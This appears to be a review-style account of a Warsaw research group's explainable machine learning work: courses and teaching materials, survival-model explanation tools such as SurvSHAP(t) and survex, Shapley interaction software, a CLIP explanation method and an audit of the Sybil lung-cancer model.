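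The same results show why the choice of measure matters. The forest ranks people well, but if Beta and Bit count a predicted risk above 50% as a prediction of death, which is DALEX's default, it flags only 15 people, six of whom were among the 233 who died. A model that predicted no deaths would be right 97.7% of the time, slightly more often than the forest. This doesn't affect who gets a vaccine first, because that depends only on how the forest ranks people.

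In the third step, Biecek and colleagues give the rule "Do not condition on future!" About 94% of the patients who died had been in hospital, compared with 25% of the survivors, so a model could predict deaths very well from hospital stays. But that model would be useless for someone who has not yet caught the virus. The lung-surgery model has a similar fault because it uses "time since surgery", which a surgeon cannot enter when advising a patient before an operation.

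Marmolejo-Ramos, Ospina and colleagues (2022), in *Ingredients for Responsible Machine Learning*, recommend the comic as extra reading for machine-learning courses. They observe that it presents predictive models without suggesting that these reveal causes. They accept this as a teaching choice, but say that readers cannot ignore causality. They are more critical of how the comic treats inference, the step from a particular dataset to general conclusions. They say it does not stress the need to verify hypotheses or the limits of applying results beyond the data, and that it leaves out uncertainty, although a model will produce a prediction even when it has little information.

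The lack of causal reasoning does little harm in the comic's example, because a vaccination list needs only good predictions of risk. It matters more for readers who later use the same charts to explain why hotel guests cancel. Two of the reviewers also had friendly ties to the project. Marmolejo-Ramos wrote one of the endorsements in *About this book*, and Juan C. Correa helped translate the comic into Spanish.

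### Courses in Warsaw and elsewhere

The Warsaw course has continued, and its later reading list deals with some of the problems in the student chapters. The 2023 plan for *eXplainable Machine Learning* at the University of Warsaw includes *General pitfalls of model-agnostic interpretation methods for machine learning models*, which warns against ignoring dependencies between variables and against unjustified causal interpretations. Wojciech Samek gave two of the lectures that year, and another session covered adversarial explanation. Biecek, Baniecki and Sobieski taught the 2024/25 course, which had three sessions on ethics. A project was worth 36 of the 100 points and an exam 30.

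The student-book format spread to another course in the same city. Warsaw University of Technology's *ML Case Studies* (2020) and its 2021 successor credit both the Munich book and *XAI Stories*. Students at the German University in Cairo also wrote a book, *Interpreting Machine Learning* (2026), for a seminar on explainable AI, but it has no known link to Warsaw.

The comic has spread more widely than the student books. Biecek, Kozak, Baniecki and Wiśniewski based a three-hour workshop on it at useR! 2021, a conference for R users, and translators have produced German, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese versions. But there is little sign that other universities teach from the comic or the books. The public repository for the 2021 student book had six stars and eight copies by other GitHub users, some of whom may have been the students. The explainable AI courses at the Jagiellonian University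 in Kraków and the University of Cambridge each recommend a single textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning* by Molnar, from the Munich seminar.

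## Student research with German partners: survival models and interactions

The model in the lung-surgery chapter gave each patient a single probability, whereas a survival model predicts a curve over time. It can also learn from censored cases, which are patients who left a study early or were still alive when it ended. Krzyziński was still a student when he became first author of a paper presenting a method for explaining survival curves. Researchers in Bremen later helped turn the method into software.

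### A contribution for every point in time

A variable can push different parts of the curve in different directions. A major operation, for example, may endanger patients in the first months and help them years later. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, therefore calculate a separate Shapley value for each variable at each time t. The values add up to the difference between the patient's predicted survival probability and the average prediction:

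S(t) for the patient − average S(t) = φ₁(t) + φ₂(t) + … + φₚ(t)

Here are some invented figures for one patient, with the contributions in percentage points:

| | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 90% | 60% |
| Operation | −8 | +15 |
| Age | −2 | −10 |
| Prediction for this patient | 80% | 65% |

Averaged over the two times, the operation would get +3.5 points, obscuring both the early danger and most of the later benefit. Krzyziński and colleagues rank the variables by adding up the absolute values of each variable's contributions over time, so that harm and benefit don't cancel out.

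They first tried the method on 1,000 artificial cases with five variables. The first variable lowered the risk early on and raised it later, three had constant effects, and the fifth was practically noise. They trained a Cox model and a random survival forest on these data. The Cox model, the standard statistical model of survival, assumes that a variable multiplies the risk by the same factor at all times, an assumption the forest doesn't make. They counted how often a variable's contribution was above zero for more than 5% of the period and below zero for more than 5%. For the first variable, this happened in 95.4% of the forest's predictions and in none of the Cox model's. The method had correctly shown that only the forest had learned the changing effect.

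Krzyziński and colleagues describe the forest's figures for the other variables as low, but the figure for the noise variable was 48.1%. That variable's contributions were probably so close to zero that small errors changed their sign. A user looking for effects that change over time should therefore also check how large the contributions are.

The main rival was SurvLIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a Cox model to similar cases and so gives each variable a single number. Krzyziński and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data for which a Cox model gave a known ranking of the variables. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with that ranking:

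| | SurvLIME | SurvSHAP(t) |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.763 | 0.917 |
| Second dataset | 0.454 | 0.745 |

This is a good result for SurvSHAP(t), since a test based on Cox models should suit SurvLIME. SurvSHAP(t)'s lower score on the second dataset may partly reflect how the known ranking was calculated. That ranking used each variable's value multiplied by its coefficient, while Shapley values measure how far a case is from the average. In the second dataset the averages were well away from zero, so the two rankings could differ even if both were right.

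The medical test used records of 299 heart-failure patients in Faisalabad, Pakistan. For the forest, the most important variables overall were ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) and serum creatinine (a measure of kidney function). SurvSHAP(t) ranked one of these two first in 260 cases. For the Cox model, SurvLIME most often ranked blood sodium first, although it was the third least important variable overall. No one knows the correct explanation for a real patient, so Krzyziński and colleagues had to use permutation importance as the standard. It describes the whole dataset, so an accurate explanation of an unusual patient may well disagree with it.

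### Software and reviews with Bremen

SurvSHAP(t) has four authors, all of whom worked in Warsaw. The German partners, Sophie Langbein and Marvin Wright, joined them for the R package *survex*, which Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023) describe. Both worked at the Leibniz Institute for Prevention Research and Epidemiology – BIPS and the University of Bremen, and Wright also had a post at the University of Copenhagen.

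The package follows the design of DALEX, with an explainer object and mostly the same command names. `predict_parts` gives SurvSHAP(t) by default, and `model_parts` shows how permutation importance changes over time. The package can wrap more than 30 kinds of survival model automatically, and it works with any other model if the user supplies a function that returns survival curves. The 2023 version handled only one type of event, so it could not, for example, treat death from cancer and death from heart disease as separate outcomes.

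The Warsaw group appears to have led this work, since the first two authors and the corresponding author, Biecek, were all at MI2.AI. The lab also supplied SurvSHAP(t) and the DALEX design. Wright had already co-written ranger, one of the random-forest packages whose models survex can explain. Polish and German public funders paid for the project.

Researchers in Bremen led the next paper, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński et al., 2024), which reviews existing methods and adapts several standard ones to survival analysis, including ceteris paribus profiles. Langbein was the first author and Wright the last, with four authors from Warsaw between them.

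The published version of *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* applies survex to 686 patients from a German breast cancer study. A random survival forest predicted slightly better than a Cox model. In the first 500 days, shuffling any variable barely affected either model's performance, because neither model predicted better than a curve that ignored the patients' characteristics. After that, the forest depended most on the number of lymph nodes containing cancer. Progesterone receptor status became more important after about 2,200 days, but few patients remained in the data by then. An ordinary importance score would have combined these periods into one ranking.

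Medical researchers now use both tools. *Multimodal Data–Driven Explainable Prognostic Model for Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events Prediction*, a multicentre heart-disease study, uses survex to explain the whole model and its predictions for individual patients. *Development, Validation, and Deployment of a Time-Dependent Machine Learning Model* applies SurvSHAP(t) to critically ill patients with heart failure, and *A Leakage-Free Survival-Modelling Benchmark for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Recurrence After Liver Transplantation* applies it to 356 transplant patients.

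Their results need careful interpretation. *Explainable Machine Learning Model for Predicting Postoperative Survival* reports that SurvSHAP(t) gives chemoradiotherapy a positive contribution for a 56-year-old with stomach cancer, and describes this as a contribution to improved survival. As with the hotel bookings, the explanation describes the model's predictions, not the causes of survival. Doctors may have given the treatment mainly to stronger patients. *Development and validation of a machine learning clinicogenomic model* applies survex to a breast cancer model's own training data. On such data, a forest can seem to rely on variables that would not help it make predictions for new patients.

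### Interactions of any size

Baniecki's work with German groups deals mainly with interactions, which Gosiewska had added to Break Down. His partners include Eyke Hüllermeier and Maximilian Muschalik at LMU Munich, and Barbara Hammer and Fabian Fumagalli at Bielefeld University. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, a Python package that calculates the contributions of groups of variables as well as single ones.

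For example, the large flat in the centre of Warsaw had Shapley values of 125 for size and 175 for district. Each includes 25, half of the interaction of 50 between size and district. shapiq can list the parts separately, as 100 for size, 150 for district and 50 for the pair.

With more variables, an interaction can depend on what else the analyst has fixed. For variables i and j and a set S of other variables, it is

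I(i, j | S) = v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)

When S is empty, this is the formula in iBreakDown. A Shapley interaction averages the formula over all sets S, giving each set size the same total weight. The average can therefore detect an interaction that appears only when a third variable has a certain value. The user can also ask for groups of three or more variables.

Computing an exact answer can take a long time because the number of possible subsets doubles with each additional variable, reaching 65,536 for sixteen variables. Muschalik and colleagues therefore implemented many ways of estimating the answer from a sample of subsets. They compared these estimates with exact answers on 100 benchmark problems.

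No estimator was best at every task. Methods that fit a weighted regression to the sampled subsets did best at explaining single predictions, while methods that group the subsets by size did best at data valuation, which measures how much each training example improves a model. Muschalik and colleagues plausibly suggest that grouping by size helps with data valuation because a model trained on more examples is usually better, so a subset's size is a good guide to its value. A single prediction, however, can jump when one particular variable is added, whatever the size of the subset.

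They also found that adding pairs made explanations much more faithful to the models than Shapley values alone. They did not test whether people could follow the longer explanations, and they warn of information overload. Participants in Baniecki's earlier kidney-injury study had complained of mental effort even though their charts were much simpler.

shapiq's general explainer is model-agnostic. A faster method for decision trees, TreeSHAP-IQ, reads the structure of the trees and cannot explain a model whose owner keeps it hidden. Munich seems to have led the project. Muschalik is the first author and hosts the code, Baniecki is the only author from Warsaw, and the German partners had developed several of the algorithms in earlier papers.

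Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) combined this work with the research on survival in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*. Their method, SurvSHAP-IQ, calculates interactions at each point in time from a model's predicted curves, so it is also model-agnostic. They prove that interactions appear in survival probabilities even when a Cox model contains none.

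Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of surviving five years. A smaller tumour would halve the hazard, the risk of dying at any given moment, and raise the chance to 77.5%. Slower cell division would also halve the hazard. With both, the chance is 88.0%, so the interaction is 88.0 − 77.5 − 77.5 + 60 = −7 points. The two factors act independently on the hazard, but survival has less room to improve as it approaches 100%. The conversion from log-odds to probabilities may have had a similar effect on the lab's earlier results for boosting models.

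This matters for one of the paper's examples, a model of survival with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. A small tumour and slow cell division each raised predicted survival, and their interaction was negative. Langbein and colleagues suggest that the model treats the two as partly redundant. That may be right, but the interaction would also be negative because each gain in predicted survival leaves less room for another. They note that only the logarithm of the hazard is free of such artefacts, so an analyst could repeat the calculation on that scale where the model allows it.

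Five of the paper's six authors were at German institutions, including the first author, Langbein, and the corresponding author, Wright. The sixth, Baniecki, was from Warsaw.

### Matching pictures with words

Baniecki led a paper with the Munich and Bielefeld researchers on models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits an image. One part of CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and the score measures how similar the two lists are. Most explanations colour the important regions of the image but do not show which word each region goes with.

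Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, give a number to each image region, each word and each pair. The method, FIxLIP, works roughly like this:

1. Hide some of the regions and words at random, keeping each one with probability p.
2. Calculate the score for many such combinations.
3. Find the numbers that best reproduce the scores when added up over the visible regions, words and pairs.

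The pair values are weighted Banzhaf interactions, named after the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. The choice of p matters because a photograph with most of its regions hidden is unlike anything in the model's training data, and p = 0.7 keeps most of the picture visible. In one example, the strongest link was between the word "doll" and a region showing the word "dollar". The model had found a match for a bad reason, just as the horse classifier had relied on a copyright tag.

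In one test, Baniecki and colleagues joined four photographs into one image and paired it with text naming one to four of the objects. They measured how much of the explanation linked each word positively to its own photograph or negatively to the others. The random baseline was 0.25.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, no pairs | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values, no pairs | 0.70 | 0.37 |
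| XCLIP, pairs only | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP with Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods that don't consider pairs did badly when there were several objects, which supports the paper's main claim. But XCLIP, which considers only pairs of a word and a region, beat FIxLIP when the text named two or more objects. FIxLIP did better when the researchers removed parts of 1,000 images and captions to check whether the explanation had identified the parts that mattered. The photograph test also assumes that the model connects the words to the right objects. If the model confuses two objects, an accurate explanation will get a low score.

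The main advantage of Banzhaf interactions over Shapley interactions is speed; they were no more accurate in the table. CLIP processes images and text separately, so 1,000 partly hidden images and 1,000 partly hidden captions give a million scores from only 2,000 runs of its two parts. This made calculating the scores more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster. The shortcut needs the separate output of each part, so it isn't available to someone who sees only the final score. A slower version works from final scores, as long as the user can hide image regions and words.

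Baniecki was the first author and Biecek the last, with the four German partners between them. In other work, Baniecki has shown that people can manipulate explanations.

### An audit of a lung cancer model

Biecek's group has since used interactions to look for faults in Sybil, a medical model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from one CT scan (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, *Auditing Sybil*, 2026). The group's co-authors worked at institutions including the Medical University of Warsaw and Harvard Medical School. None listed a German institution, although the audit's software extends shapiq.

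The S(H)NAP audit has two parts, SHNAP and SNAP. In SHNAP, a generative model replaces nodules, small growths in the lung, with realistic healthy tissue. Sybil then scores the scan with every possible combination of nodules present, and Shapley interactions divide the score among them. In SNAP, the software inserts a known nodule at many places and records how the score changes.

Two radiologists could not reliably tell 20 pieces of real healthy tissue from 20 artificial ones. They were right 57% of the time. The test was too small to rule out subtle differences that might affect Sybil.

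Sobieski and colleagues report that Sybil behaves almost as if it added up the effects of separate nodules, plus some interactions between pairs. A single contribution always fits a scan with one nodule perfectly, and two contributions plus an interaction always fit a scan with two, so only scans with three or more nodules test the claim about pairs.

Sobieski and colleagues learned more from inserting nodules. They combined 20 nodules with 12 scans and made about 200,000 insertions. Consistent with medical knowledge, Sybil reacted more strongly to nodules in the upper lobes, where they are more likely to be cancerous, and treated the left and right lungs alike. However, its response to malignant nodules weakened near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually starts. This was a tendency with many exceptions, since distance from the edge alone explained only 7%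 of the variation and the effect differed a lot between nodules. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that the cause is how Sybil's neural network handles image borders, but they did not test this.

They also found serious errors in individual patients. In one person without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the chest. In another scan, Sybil reacted to what looked like a metal fastener on a hospital gown. A patient with cancer got a low score, and nodules accounted for only 11% of it. These cases are good reasons to investigate Sybil before hospitals rely on it, but they don't show how often such errors occur. A developer could find out by removing the electrodes from every scan that has them and counting how many patients move to a different risk group.

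SHNAP and SNAP need only Sybil's inputs and outputs, so they could in principle test a commercial model whose workings are secret. But the auditors used a third variant to find the electrodes and the fastener, and it relied on Sybil's internal attention maps to choose which regions to replace. To test a closed model, they would need another way to choose those regions.
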